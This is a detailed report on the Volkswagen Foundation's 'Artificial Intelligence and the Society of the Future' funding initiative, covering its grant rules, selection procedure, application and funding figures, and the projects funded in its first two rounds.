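# Projects Funded by the Volkswagen Foundation's AI and Society Initiative

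## How the initiative chose and recorded its projects

"Artificial Intelligence and the Society of the Future" was a German research funding programme that ran from 2017 to 2025. Through it, the Volkswagen Foundation funded teams of computer scientists or engineers and social scientists, lawyers or philosophers to study the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) on society. According to *AI & Society*, the foundation's July 2025 retrospective, the programme supported 48 planning grants and workshops and 21 multi-year projects with a total of 35.9 million euros. Their subjects include criminal justice, cancer care and local newspapers.

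### The foundation and the launch

The Volkswagen Foundation does not belong to the car maker. The Federal Republic of Germany and the state of Lower Saxony agreed to create it in 1961 and endowed it with the proceeds from privatising the Volkswagen company. It began work in Hanover in 1962 as an independent charitable foundation under civil law. According to its annual report, *status 2025*, it is the largest private research funder in Germany, with capital of about 4.3 billion euros.

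In 2025 the foundation approved 309.6 million euros from two separate sources. What it calls general funding (107.6 million euros) comes from the return on its own capital. The other 202 million went to zukunft.niedersachsen, a programme for research in Lower Saxony that the foundation runs jointly with the state's science ministry. That money comes mainly from dividends on Volkswagen shares that the state holds. The AI initiative was part of general funding.

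The push for the initiative came partly from engineers. Franz Dettenwanger, who directed the initiative with Hanna Wielandt, told Jones in *We Need Interdisciplinary Cooperation on Equal Terms* about a robotics workshop the foundation sponsored in 2016. Several engineers there had asked for experts in ethics, law and social science to study the effects of AI systems "before it is too late". Wielandt said the initiative also grew out of the foundation's existing offer for young researchers who wanted to approach social questions with new technical methods.

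Before it put the plan to its Board of Trustees, the foundation checked whether such mixed teams were realistic. In 2017 it invited about 50 selected researchers to the town of Einbeck for a week. They discussed AI and how people from different disciplines could cooperate without one side becoming the junior partner. Dettenwanger recalled that the differences in research culture and language were obvious, but that the foundation came away convinced. Ulrike Bischler, a funding officer at the foundation, said in its retrospective that the first teams formed at this workshop and that the first call benefited enormously.

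The board approved the initiative in November 2017. The foundation, whose German name is VolkswagenStiftung, listed it as one of five new programmes for that year in *Mehr Fördermittel und neue Initiativen* (2018). Some of the foundation's pages date the initiative to 2018 because the first deadline fell on 5 July of that year. The initiative's title also varies. The early English title was "Artificial Intelligence – Its Impact on the Society of Tomorrow", and the German title kept that wording.

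*Artificial Intelligence*, the Volkswagen Foundation notice that announced the first deadlines, also gave the reasons for the initiative. One was image recognition software that infers a person's sexual orientation from a photograph, which could be dangerous in countries that prohibit homosexuality. Another was the hope of better tumour diagnosis. The foundation also pointed to programs that learn on their own, so even their designers no longer fully understand what they do.

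Two terms from this debate recur in the projects. An algorithmic decision-making (ADM) system is software that makes or supports decisions about people by applying rules, often learned from data. Explainability is the degree to which people can get understandable reasons for what an AI system does.

### What the foundation would pay for

The Volkswagen Foundation offered two types of grant under its call rules, *Artificial Intelligence and the Society of the Future* (2019). A Planning Grant gave a team up to 150,000 euros over nine to twelve months to find members, settle on a topic and write a proposal for a larger project. A Full Grant provided up to 1.5 million euros over up to four years for as many as five research groups working together.

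Planning Grants were new to the foundation. They came out of the Einbeck workshop, where it had become clear that teams needed time to find each other and develop a common language. The grants were optional, and Wielandt told Jones that having one gave a team no formal advantage when it competed for a Full Grant. She also said that unsuccessful teams reported gaining a lot from the preparation.

Researchers at any career stage after the doctorate could apply. The lead applicant had to work at an institution in Germany, but partners from abroad were welcome. A Full Grant can have several principal investigators, the researchers who lead a project or one of its groups. The foundation covered the direct costs of all partners but not overheads, the general running costs that a university would otherwise charge to a project. It funded only academic institutions and did not process applications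 already submitted to another funder in similar form.

According to the German version, the VolkswagenStiftung's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2019), a team needed both technical expertise and expertise from the social sciences or the humanities. The English version is less clear, because its requirement of expertise in "engineering, social sciences and / or humanities" could be read as allowing a team of engineers alone.

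The foundation would not fund the further development of AI systems without a study of their effects on society, or projects that used AI merely as a new method for answering questions in social science. A plan to build a better image classifier, or a sociologist's plan to run machine learning over a million newspaper articles, would therefore have qualified only if the team also studied how such tools affect the people who use them or live with their results.

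After consultation, the foundation could also invite proposals that fitted neither grant type, such as symposia, public debates, publications or science communication. Running projects could apply for extra money to communicate their work to the public.

These rules date from November 2019, after the deadlines for the first two rounds had passed. The limits for a Full Grant, 1.5 million euros and four years, were the same in the original announcement.

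### From application to approval

For a Planning Grant there was a single stage, entirely in writing:

1. The team submitted a description of up to three pages in English, with short CVs and a budget.
2. Foundation staff checked that it complied with the rules.
3. A panel of reviewers wrote brief assessments.
4. The foundation announced its decision about six months after submission, usually without giving reasons, because of the number of applications.

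A Full Grant took two stages:

1. The team submitted an outline of up to five pages, with a work plan and a separate budget for each principal investigator.
2. After a formal check by the staff, the panel compared the outlines in what Wielandt called "quick assessments" and drew up a shortlist.
3. Shortlisted teams wrote a full proposal.
4. They then presented the project to the reviewers in Hanover and discussed it with them.

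The foundation planned about five months for each stage, ten in all. For Full Grants the final decision lay with the Board of Trustees.

The panel had eight to ten members from several countries and disciplines. Dettenwanger told Jones that the foundation assembled a new panel to suit the applications, and that the reviewers discussed the proposals together across disciplines. Wielandt said reviewers were hard to find because other institutions wanted the same experts.

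Reviewers judged the relevance of the topic and the quality and originality of the idea. They also considered whether the project needed several disciplines, what the cooperation would add, whether it might produce new methods, and how suitable the team was. The English rules include the expected advance on existing knowledge, which is not on the German list. Wielandt said that the foundation was explicitly looking for high-risk projects with an open outcome. Risk is not among the written criteria, although reviewers could consider it under "originality".

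The actual timetable varied. The foundation recorded the first Full Grants under 2018, less than six months after the July deadline, so that round must have taken less than the ten months given in the later rules. For outlines from July 2019, it scheduled the board's decision for June 2020, eleven months later.

### How many applied, and how many succeeded

Figures exist for the first two deadlines.

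| Deadline | Planning Grant applications | Planning Grants | Full Grant outlines | Full Grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2018 | more than 120 | 19 | about 44 (implied by the success rate) | 6 |
| July 2019 | 75 | 17 | 83 | 8 |

The July 2018 figures for Planning Grants come from Dettenwanger's interview. The July 2019 figures and the count of 83 outlines come from the VolkswagenStiftung's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2019*. The eight Full Grants that followed are reported in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Volkswagen Foundation funds two AI projects*. Fewer than one in six Planning Grant applications succeeded at the first deadline, and 23 percent succeeded at the second. The success rate for Full Grants at the second deadline was just under 10 percent.

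The figure of 44 outlines is inferred from the VolkswagenStiftung's *Jahresbericht 2018*, which gives a success rate of 13.6 percent for Full Grants. Six approvals out of 44 would produce that rate. For some other programmes, the foundation noted that the rate covered only proposals whose outlines had passed a first review. It made no such note for these grants, so the 44 were probably all the outlines.

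The foundation's annual reports give larger numbers, but their approval counts are higher than the number of projects. For 2018, the foundation reported 183 applications and 43 approvals worth 8.8 million euros. The 43 approvals include supplementary ones, and the foundation named only six collaborative projects and twelve Planning Grants among them.

For 2019, the foundation reported 201 applications and 36 approvals, a rate of 17.9 percent. These figures appear to combine both Planning Grant deadlines, which had 19 approvals from "more than 120" applications and 17 from 75. But if all 36 approvals belong to 2019, it is unclear what the twelve Planning Grants in the 2018 report were. Another passage in that report gives 19 instead of twelve. The rates for each deadline are safer to use than either annual total.

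### What the official totals add up to

In the sections that follow, a round is one of the three batches of Full Grants that the foundation announced. The batches had five, eight and seven projects, or 20 in all, but the official total is 21. The missing project probably belongs to the first round, because the Volkswagen Foundation's *Five Projects Approved in "Artificial Intelligence" Funding Initiative* lists five projects, while Dettenwanger and the annual report for 2018 both give six.

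The number of Planning Grants is also uncertain. *Artificial Intelligence and the Society of the Future (completed)*, the Volkswagen Foundation's official programme page, lists all 48 as Planning Grants, but the July 2025 look back calls them "planning grants and workshops". The rules allowed the foundation to invite symposia, so the second description is plausible, and the true number of Planning Grants may be a little below 48.

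If every grant had reached its ceiling, the bill would have been:

48 × 150,000 + 21 × 1,500,000 = 7.2 million + 31.5 million = 38.7 million euros

The foundation spent 35.9 million, or 93 percent of that. Most teams evidently asked for close to the maximum and got it.

The foundation announced around 7 million euros for the first round and around 12 million for the second. The Volkswagen Foundation's *Artificial Intelligence*, the press release on the seven new projects, gives 9.8 million for the third. The total is 28.8 million for 20 projects, an average of 1.44 million. That leaves 7.1 million for everything else, and 48 Planning Grants at the ceiling of 150,000 euros would use up all of it. Either the 21st project was small or some of the grants were well below the ceiling. The sums for 2018 suggest a small project, since the five announced projects leave 1.8 million euros for the sixth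 and the twelve Planning Grants together. This is only a hint, because the figures are rounded to the nearest million.

The total also kept growing after the last round. It was 33.9 million euros when the foundation announced the third batch, two million below the final figure. Miriam Reinhart, the project manager, said in the look back that projects could extend their work, move money between purposes or add new topics, especially during the pandemic. A project's recorded amount, listed in the foundation's grants database, can therefore be higher than its announced amount, given in the press release at the time of approval, without either being wrong.

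### The grants database and its limits

A project record is a project's entry in that public database, which the foundation overhauled in 2026. According to zukunft.niedersachsen's *The Grants Database Lists Our Funded Research Projects* (2026), a notice dated 29 June, the database covers "many of the research projects approved since 2004", so a missing record does not prove that the foundation never funded a project. Users can filter the list, run free-text searches and look up projects, people and institutions.

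Stored copies of the records include each project's dates and recorded amount but not the researchers' names. Principal investigators' names have to come from university pages, which teams sometimes write at the start of a project and never update.

Project numbers changed with the overhaul, so a number in an older paper's acknowledgements may no longer lead to the right record. The project's title is a better search term.

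This report counts a project as part of the initiative only if the project's record or an official announcement names the initiative. A looser rule, such as "AI projects with Volkswagen Foundation money", would include much other work. For instance, the foundation and Lower Saxony's science ministry supported 14 social science projects on digitalisation with 7.9 million euros, as the press service idw reported, and some of that research concerns AI. The foundation's theme page, *Artificial Intelligence*, also features a citizens' assembly on AI and freedom and a week of symposia on the ethics of AI in research, held in August 2024. More recently, zukunft.niedersachsen has offered up to two million euros over five years to new AI research groups in Lower Saxony. None of these went through the selection procedure described above.

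## First round: five Full Grants and the Planning Grants of 2019

The table lists the five Full Grants that the Volkswagen Foundation announced for the first round, with dates from the project records.

| Project | Institutions | Principal investigators | Start and end | Announced (million euros) | Recorded (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The implications of conversing with intelligent machines in everyday life (IMPACT) | Universities of Duisburg-Essen, Bielefeld and Kassel; Lutheran University of Applied Sciences Nuremberg | Nicole Krämer (lead), Barbara Hammer, Stefan Kopp, Arne Manzeschke, Alexander Roßnagel | May 2019 – Nov 2023 | 1.5 | 1,492,900 |
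| Individualising and democratizing cancer patient care via Artificial Intelligence | German Cancer Research Center; European Molecular Biology Laboratory, Heidelberg; Heidelberg Academy of Sciences; Charité, Berlin | not named by the foundation | July 2019 – Apr 2024 | 1.4 | 1,621,728 |
| Deciding about, by, and together with algorithmic decision making systems | Technical University of Kaiserslautern; Hans Bredow Institute, Hamburg; Zeppelin University; University of Birmingham | not named by the foundation | Mar 2019 – Sep 2023 | 1.5 | 1,752,800 |
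| RethiCare – Re-thinking Care Robots | Bauhaus-Universität Weimar; Chemnitz University of Technology; University of Southern Denmark | Eva Hornecker, Wolfgang Sattler, Andreas Bischof, Norbert Krüger | May 2019 – Feb 2023 | 1.2 | 1,153,300 |
| Bias and Discrimination in Big Data and Algorithmic Processing (BIAS) | Leibniz University Hannover | Eirini Ntoutsi; Dietmar Hübner also took part | Jan 2019 – Jan 2024 | 1.4 | 1,609,100 |

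The announced amounts total 7.0 million euros, and the recorded amounts total 7.63 million, 9 percent more. The cancer, criminal justice and bias projects account for the increase, and each ended above the 1.5 million euros that the call rules allowed.

According to the press release, each project would run for three to four years. Only the care robot project finished within four years. IMPACT and the criminal justice project exceeded four years by seven months, the cancer project by ten and the bias project by thirteen. The extra time did not always come with more money. *The implications of conversing with intelligent machines in everyday life*, the Volkswagen Foundation's record of IMPACT, lists a sum slightly below the announced 1.5 million.

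### Machines at home and in care homes

IMPACT, led by the social psychologist Nicole Krämer, studied how talking to machines every day affects people's picture of the machine, the way they speak and the relationships they form. Krämer told Tim Schröder for *When the black box talks to us* that people in conversation have at least some idea of how the other person thinks, but they have none with a device because they do not know how it produces its answers.

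The researchers planned to study three groups of users. With children, they were mainly interested in how they bond with the device. They intended to follow 20 children for several months through home visits and camera recordings, using audio books as an incentive to keep talking to the device. Krämer mentioned American findings that children who are used to giving orders to voice assistants forget to say "please" and "thank you". Her team wanted to see whether such habits carry over to how children talk to people.

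Barbara Hammer, a computer scientist in Bielefeld, had to solve a technical problem involving the same children. If a child called a radio play "daft", the system would have to ask a sensible question to find out whether the child disliked all radio plays or just that episode.

The work with adults focused on transparency. The team designed a health app for people with back problems, which would also show users the data it had stored about them. The team planned to test versions with more and less detail. Preliminary studies had found that some users would rather not have this information while others wanted more of it, so the app would have to adapt to each person.

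The third group was older people, some of whom have few chances to talk to anyone. Speakers tend to take on each other's accent, choice of words and pace, which researchers call alignment. Krämer expected heavy users of voice devices to slip fairly soon into commands and short sentences, but the long-term effects were unclear. The team planned to begin with voice devices and later use Billie, an on-screen character that Stefan Kopp's group in Bielefeld had helped to develop. It also planned to hold an ethics workshop where laypeople could give their views, and to recruit them through newspaper advertisements.

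The team held its closing conference in Berlin on 6 and 7 March, apparently in 2023. Moritz Cordes, who wrote a critical report on it, writes that the children in the field studies were quick to trust voice assistants. In his example, a child asks Alexa whether it can keep a secret, and Alexa replies that it is as silent as a grave. Participants agreed that this was a problem and discussed whether such devices should always have to disclose that they are not people. Burkhard Schafer, one of the speakers, saw some value in non-disclosure, for instance in entertainment, where users want to immerse themselves in a simulation.

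Cordes gives no numbers for the children's trust. Aike Horstmann of the project pointed out that the psychological studies measured perceived trustworthiness. They can therefore show that a child believes a device, but not whether the device is trustworthy.

Much of the conference dealt with explanations. André Artelt had worked on counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have had to be different for the system to decide otherwise. A rejected loan applicant might learn that a higher income would have changed the result. Schafer objected that the applicant may instead want to know why somebody with similar credentials got the loan. Answering that means disclosing something about the other person, which raises data protection problems. Schafer also warned that transparency rules can move responsibility from the manufacturer to the user, because the user has been fully informed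 of the risks.

Cordes's main complaint was that speaker after speaker began by asserting that machines have no consciousness, emotions or moral standing, and treated this as settled. Cordes thinks the speakers should have given their audience an argument and could have abstained from judgment, but does not argue that machines do have these things. The dispute is relevant to Krämer's question about manners. Cordes thinks children should be polite to voice assistants for two reasons: rudeness to a device hardly helps a child learn not to be rude to people, and future systems might come to deserve politeness. The first reason holds even if machines never have moral standing, but it depends on habits carrying over from devices to people, and Cordes's report contains no results on that.

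Eva Hornecker, a professor of human-computer interaction in Weimar, told the Volkswagen Foundation that many visions of robots that replace human care "tend to neglect human needs". She and her colleagues on the care robot team therefore looked at machines that do not resemble people and could be part of everyday objects or furniture. According to Bauhaus-Universität Weimar's *ReThinking Care Robotics*, computer scientists and product designers worked with the Danish robotics group, the sociologist Andreas Bischof and two care institutions. They built prototypes quickly and developed them in close contact with users.

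One of the prototypes is Bibo, a cup that moves to remind people with dementia to drink. Kollakidou and colleagues published papers on it in 2021 and 2023. The second covers design, ethical considerations and "first observations in use", which suggests early evidence, well short of proof that people with the cup drink more. Marchetti and colleagues studied how care home residents with dementia responded to a floor-washing robot shaped like an animal, and whether they took it for a pet or an appliance. The two studies are among 14 publications from 2020 to 2024 on the Weimar list.

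Another prototype is a robot that waters plants. According to *Robotics in elderly care*, an article on esanum, a website for doctors, it saves the nursing staff this work and entertains the residents. It does not always run smoothly, so the residents sometimes have to clear the way for it, which the article describes as part of its appeal. The group also made two devices for intimacy in old age: a blanket that vibrates on the body, and a glove with openings through which two people can touch each other and produce sounds and vibrations.

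ReThiCare began in January 2018, half a year before the initiative's first applications were due, when the foundation gave the Weimar researchers a small grant to prepare a proposal. They used it to bring their future partners to Weimar, teach a student project on technology in care and attend a care technology conference in Oldenburg.

The Full Grant was originally for three years, but the foundation extended it until early 2023. Bauhaus-Universität Weimar's *Robotics in nursing care* (January 2019) put the grant at 1,154,300 euros. The final sum in the Volkswagen Foundation's *RethiCare* record is 1,000 euros lower, so the extension evidently brought no extra money.

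### Systems that help decide about people

The other three projects dealt with software that supports decisions about people who may never use it themselves. The title of the criminal justice project, "Deciding about, by, and together with algorithmic decision making systems", outlines its research plan. The researchers set out to compare decisions about a person made by humans alone, by an ADM system alone, and by humans working with such a system. "About" refers to a political community's earlier decision on whether and how to use ADM in its criminal justice system.

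The foundation said it chose this field because ADM is attractive to criminal justice systems, which are short of money, and because a wrong decision can have extremely grave consequences for the person concerned. It also said that US civil liberties unions such as the ACLU had even advocated ADM at all stages of the criminal process to avoid human bias.

The foundation also described ADM systems as improving over time by learning from their correct and incorrect decisions. This is difficult in criminal justice. If a court keeps someone in prison, nobody finds out whether that person would have offended again if released, so the data do not record whether the decision was a mistake.

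Sources differ on this project's funding and dates. The Volkswagen Foundation announced about 1.5 million euros, but its project record, *Deciding about, by, and together with algorithmic decision making systems*, lists 1,752,800 euros and a period from 1 March 2019 to 30 September 2023. The University of Birmingham's record of the same title lists 1 June 2019 to 31 December 2023, which is also 55 months but starts three months later. Neither institution explains its figures.

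In Hannover, philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists studied bias in hiring, university admissions, lending and crime prediction. They started from evidence that algorithms often reinforce the bias in their data. A program that learns from a company's past hiring decisions, for example, can reproduce the preferences of the people who made them. Dietmar Hübner, a philosopher on the project, told the Volkswagen Foundation that computers' decisions can be as racist or misogynistic as those of humans.

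The philosophers analysed what terms such as "bias" and "discrimination" mean when an algorithm makes the decision, and the lawyers examined how existing law deals with them. The technical part consisted of methods for detecting discrimination and strategies for reducing it, according to the University of the Bundeswehr Munich's *Volkswagen Foundation project*. This order makes sense because a programmer cannot remove bias from a system until someone has defined bias. *Big Data, Machine Learning*, a German article about the project, contrasts an easy case, in which an algorithm plainly had a technical defect, with others that are much harder to grasp.

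The dates of BIAS vary even more than those of the criminal justice project:

- January 2019 to January 2024 in *Bias and Discrimination in Big Data and Algorithmic Processing*, the Volkswagen Foundation's record
- 19 December 2018 to 18 December 2022 in AIML's *BIAS*, a page by the research group of Eirini Ntoutsi, one of the principal investigators
- December 2018 to November 2022 on the Munich page
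- September 2019 to September 2023 in L3S's *Bias and Discrimination in Big Data and Algorithmic Processing*, from a research centre in Hannover

Ntoutsi's group and the Munich page both list a duration of exactly four years, which was probably the original plan. The foundation's record is the better source for the actual end date.

The cancer project aimed to make personalised medicine, which fits treatment to the individual patient, benefit people in rural areas as much as people in cities. The researchers chose prostate cancer and a model region of roughly 6.6 million people, 8 percent of the German population. They planned to train deep learning classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories, on clinical measurements of patients over time and on "multi-omic" data, which combine several layers of molecular information such as genes and proteins. The results would guide treatment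 decisions.

The initiative's rules required more than a classifier, and the normative half of the project covered fairness, equal access, the sharing of staff, equipment and knowledge between hospitals, and the human right to health. The Volkswagen Foundation's record, *Individualising & democratizing cancer patient care via Artificial Intelligence*, describes these aims but contains no results, so it does not show how far the regional model progressed.

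### The kick-off meeting of November 2019

The foundation held a kick-off symposium for its grant holders on 7 and 8 November 2019 at Herrenhausen Palace in Hanover. By then BIAS had been running for ten months. *EIS at the Volkswagen Foundation's Kick-Off Symposium* (Explainable Intelligent Systems, 2019) describes keynotes and presentations by the grant recipients. The Explainable Intelligent Systems (EIS) team, still in its planning phase, brought a poster and had five minutes for a talk. Its members also met other teams, including the one from BIAS.

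### Planning Grants that began in 2019

The foundation approved 19 Planning Grants at the July 2018 deadline, but only nine from 2019 are identifiable. Three of the nine led to Full Grants in the second round: EIS, AI FORA (on AI systems that assess human behaviour) and CAIUS (on AI in cities).

Freie Universität Berlin's grant was about the power of technology companies. Genia Kostka and Sabrina Habich-Sobiegalla wanted to know how policy can let AI companies innovate while limiting their ability to profit at society's expense. According to the university's *VW Funding*, they assembled ten technical and social scientists in three working groups, one each for Germany and the EU, the United States, and China. The university's *Workshop State-Business Relations in the Field of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes the three-day workshop they held with 25 experts in August 2019.

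The University of Tübingen's *Can software be "responsible"?* examined whether the programmer, the IT company, the product's vendor or its user is responsible when a program, for instance in an autonomous car, makes a decision in a situation that the programmer did not foresee. The researchers used software engineering and case studies of how society came to accept earlier inventions. They held three workshops at Hohentübingen Castle between May and October, and the university's published programme lists speakers from BMW and Siemens.

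The Hagen project treated AI systems as "virtual citizens". Its sociologists started from the idea that people justify everyday decisions by appealing to competing moral orders. On this view, people have to keep negotiating what is fair, so an engineer cannot build fairness into a system as a fixed property. The team wanted to create "spaces of negotiation" where humans and learning machines would negotiate fairness together. FernUniversität in Hagen's *AI as ‚virtual citizens‘ in a plural and dynamic society* (2024) dates the project's start to April 2019, while the Volkswagen Foundation's *AI as "virtual citizens" in a plural and dynamic society* dates it to November 2019.

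Two grants are known only from untitled records. In the one on human resources, the applicants argued that society's well-balanced procedures for protecting employees, company interests and personal data stop working when the people involved do not understand algorithms. The Volkswagen Foundation gave them 140,000 euros. The other grant was for research on medicine. According to the foundation's summary, the doctor is usually a patient's only source of information about their own case today, and the applicants wanted to study what changes when an AI system becomes a third party to that relationship.

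The largest Planning Grant went to a project on image recognition and how to make it understandable through visual interfaces and teaching tools. The Volkswagen Foundation's *How Do Intelligent Machines See the World?* lists the grant at 228,800 euros, more than 50 percent above the official maximum of 150,000. Three Full Grants also exceeded their limit, so the ceilings indicate how much teams could apply for, not how much they finally received.

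A dash in the table means that no later Full Grant is known. The AI FORA entry is based on an untitled Volkswagen Foundation record. The record's subject and nine-month term match the description in the University of Mainz's *New Research Project* (2019). There is no record for CAIUS, but the team presented the project in Mannheim in May 2019, according to CAIUS.

| Planning Grant | Institution and lead, where known | Start and end | Recorded amount (euros) | Full Grant |
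|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can software be "responsible"? | University of Tübingen | Mar 2019 – Feb 2020 (Tübingen: Apr 2019 – Mar 2020) | 149,800 | – |
| Explainable Intelligent Systems (EIS) | Saarland University and partners | Apr – Dec 2019 | 149,900 | yes |
| AI FORA (probable match) | University of Mainz | Apr – Dec 2019 | 149,900 | yes |
| CAIUS | Stuttgart Media University, Kai Eckert | under way by May 2019 | no record | yes |
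| Algorithms in human resources (project number 0064938) | unknown | June 2019 – May 2020 | 140,000 | – |
| State-business relations in the Field of Artificial Intelligence | Free University of Berlin, Genia Kostka and Sabrina Habich-Sobiegalla | July 2019 – June 2020 | 149,900 | – |
| How Do Intelligent Machines See the World? | unknown | July 2019 – June 2020 | 228,800 | – |
| AI as "virtual citizens" in a plural and dynamic society | University of Hagen, with Pompeu Fabra University and the Technical University of Darmstadt | Nov 2019 – July 2020 (Hagen: from Apr 2019) | 136,100 | – |
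| Medical AI between patient and doctor (project number 0064136) | unknown | Dec 2019 – Nov 2020 | 150,000 | – |

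## Second round: eight Full Grants and the Planning Grants of 2020

The Volkswagen Foundation approved eight Full Grants in the second round, for around 12 million euros in total. A dash in the table means a name or an announced amount is unconfirmed.

| Project | Institutions | Principal investigators | Start and end | Announced (million euros) | Recorded (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable Intelligent Systems (EIS) | Saarland University; TU Dortmund University; University of Bayreuth | Eva Schmidt, Lena Kästner, Georg Borges, Ulla Wessels, Markus Langer, Holger Hermanns | May 2021 – May 2024 | – | 1,859,990 |
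| Human-AI-Interaction in Healthcare | LMU Munich and partners | Susanne Gaube (lead) | Dec 2020 – Sep 2025 | – | 1,462,000 |
| AI FORA | University of Mainz (lead); University of Girona and others | Petra Ahrweiler (lead), Beatriz López | June 2021 – Jan 2025 | – | 1,455,600 |
| Consequences of AI for Urban Societies (CAIUS) | University of Mannheim; Stuttgart Media University; LMU Munich | Heiner Stuckenschmidt, Frauke Kreuter, Ruben Bach, Christoph Kern, Kai Eckert | Dec 2020 – Jan 2026 | 1.5 | 2,095,194 |
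| Individual autonomy and misinformation online (project number 0067151) | Max Planck Institute for Human Development, Berlin; University of Bristol; Northeastern University | – | Feb 2021 – Dec 2025 | – | 1,440,300 |
| Deliberation Laboratory (DeLab) | University of Göttingen; Warsaw University of Technology; Universities of Konstanz, Maastricht and Dundee | Valentin Gold (lead) | Aug 2021 – Dec 2026 | 1.5 | 1,907,268 |
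| Bots Building Bridges (3B) | Bielefeld University | – | Aug 2021 – Apr 2026 | – | 1,499,100 |
| Towards a science of curiosity | Max Planck Institutes for Human Development, for Biological Cybernetics and for Intelligent Systems | – | May 2021 – May 2025 | 1.5 | 2,175,563 |

This list is reconstructed from the research institutes' notices and the grants database. The notices confirm that there were eight projects, but each describes only the institute's own. The rest comes from the database, which lists eight Full Grants with project numbers between 0067145 and 0067204 and start dates between December 2020 and August 2021.

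The grant amounts support the match. Four of the recorded amounts are below 1.5 million euros and add up to 5.86 million. If the other four grants started at the 1.5 million ceiling, the total is 11.86 million, which rounds to the announced 12 million. The entry on online autonomy is the least certain, because the stored copy of the Volkswagen Foundation record has no title and only its subject links it to the Max Planck project.

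The recorded amounts now total 13.9 million euros, 16 percent above the announcement. EIS, CAIUS, DeLab and the curiosity project account for the increase.

The earliest dated notice of the round is the University of Göttingen's *Discussion and de-escalation in social media* (2020), a press release of 15 December. Two of the projects had officially started two weeks earlier. Only EIS and AI FORA finished within four years, and the curiosity project took four years and one month. DeLab is due to end on 31 December 2026, after five years and five months.

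### Explainable Intelligent Systems, from plan to project

Explainable Intelligent Systems (EIS) examined each step of the common argument that AI systems must explain their decisions because otherwise nobody can trust them or take responsibility for the results. According to its website, the team studied what society can appropriately want from such systems, how understanding them helps to achieve it, and how explainability leads to understanding. The argument can fail at each step. For example, a doctor may receive an explanation and not understand it, or understand it but lack the time to act on it.

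The team expected the answers to depend on the case. A programmer looking for an error might want to know how much weight the system gave to each variable, but a rejected job applicant could do little with that information. The team therefore aimed for a "context-sensitive framework" to guide research and policy.

EIS also shows how the two types of grant worked together:

- **July 2018:** Applications for the first Planning Grants are due.
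- **April 2019:** The nine-month Planning Grant of 149,900 euros begins.
- **July 2019:** Outlines for the second round of Full Grants are due.
- **December 2019:** The Planning Grant ends.
- **May 2021:** The Full Grant begins.
- **May 2024:** The Full Grant ends, with a recorded amount of 1,859,990 euros.

The outline was due about three months into the planning phase, so the team had to settle on its topic early but could use most of the phase to prepare the full proposal. Neither grant funded any work during the 16 months from January 2020 to April 2021. Almost three years passed between the first application and the start of the main project.

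The Planning Grant came to about 16,700 euros a month and the Full Grant to about 50,300. The final sum in the Volkswagen Foundation's record for *Explainable Intelligent Systems (EIS)* is 24 percent above 1.5 million euros, which was both the amount a team could apply for and the average amount announced in this round.

The idea changed somewhat between the two stages. The Volkswagen Foundation's earlier record, for the Planning Grant, lists traffic control, health care, human resources, the police and the courts as places where intelligent systems help people decide. The later record starts from society's demands that people be able to see that a system is trustworthy, make competent and responsible decisions with it, and keep their autonomy.

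According to TU Dortmund University's *New Collaborative Project on AI Decisions*, the team includes the philosopher Eva Schmidt in Dortmund and five colleagues at Saarland University, and the project covers computer science, philosophy, psychology and law. The team organised a workshop series, "Issues in Explainable AI", with partners in Cambridge, Delft and Hannover. The Hannover partner was Leibniz University, where BIAS was also based.

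### Doctors who get advice from a machine

The healthcare project studied people who receive such advice at work. It started from the promise that AI will improve diagnosis and reduce medical errors. The Volkswagen Foundation's *Human-AI-Interaction in Healthcare* record lists three reasons why even an accurate program might not do this: it may be hard to use, and doctors may distrust it or trust it too much.

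Suppose a doctor working alone is right in 80 of 100 cases and the program in 90. A doctor who always ignores the program is still right in 80. A doctor who always follows it is right in 90, but makes all ten of the program's mistakes. To do better than 90, the doctor has to recognise some of the cases where the program is wrong.

The researchers asked how healthcare workers' views of AI relate to how they use it, how the presentation of its advice affects their decisions, and whether a support system designed around its users could reduce errors. According to the Human-AI-Interaction project's *Susanne Gaube* page, the project's leader is a psychologist at LMU Munich who also works on infection prevention, including hand hygiene.

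In September 2024, team members presented two studies at a psychology congress in Vienna. One tracked people's eye movements while they made diagnoses with the help of AI. The other examined skin cancer screening using a conjoint experiment, in which participants choose between options that differ in several features. Researchers use these choices to estimate how much each feature matters.

The team also analysed patents and commercial products for AI in mental health care. According to In-Mind's *Doctor, meet AI*, regulators had cleared only seven AI applications in mental health care as of 2024, despite a surge in patents. One of the seven recommends antidepressants based on a patient's medical history and genetic data.

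### Who gets public services

AI FORA and CAIUS both studied public authorities that use AI to distribute scarce resources. AI FORA focused on social assessment, in which an administration scores citizens to decide who receives a service. According to the project's Volkswagen Foundation record, such systems classify people as legal or fraudulent recipients, deserving or undeserving, and needy or not needy. These categories all involve value judgments, and the project examined what happens when an administration leaves those judgments to a machine.

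The team began with case studies in several countries, including Ukraine, the United States, Nigeria, Iran, India and China. The researchers involved people from government, industry, law and civil society, and paid special attention to vulnerable groups. They then planned to simulate future scenarios on a computer and test policies in the simulation before anyone applied them in reality. The University of Mainz's *Research Design* also describes a "co-creation lab", where researchers and members of the public would design better systems together. The team could build on a demonstrator and a feasibility study from its Planning Grant.

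The main finding was that the criteria for receiving state services depend heavily on culture and context. Even within one society, people disagree about them and keep renegotiating them. In the University of Mainz's *How could artificial intelligence be used globally to increase fairness*, project leader Petra Ahrweiler concluded that developing one standard system for worldwide use is not enough, and called for adaptable systems developed with everyone they affect.

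The case studies support the first half of this conclusion better than the second. If countries disagree about who deserves help, a single set of criteria will be wrong in many of them. But an adaptable system will not necessarily be fair. Two people in the same circumstances could get different decisions depending on where and when they apply, and a majority could use its influence to exclude an unpopular group. Ahrweiler's emphasis on vulnerable groups addresses the risk of exclusion only if these groups have real influence on the design. The team was still preparing a publication on its simulation results when idw carried the university's release.

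CAIUS studied smart cities, which use data and software to run public services. In the planning phase, the team was interested in what it called "desolidarisation". According to the CAIUS website, detailed profiling can disadvantage people who have a bad profile or none at all. The team planned to study this in the Rhine-Neckar region around Mannheim.

By the time of the Full Grant, the project was studying social inequality more generally, using agent-based modelling. An agent-based model simulates many individuals who each follow set rules, and shows the combined effect of their behaviour. Suppose a city lets software set the price of a service according to demand. Poorer residents stop using it, so the data show little demand in their districts, and the software moves the service elsewhere. Each step looks reasonable, but the gap between rich and poor districts grows. A simulation can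 reveal this effect before a city introduces the software.

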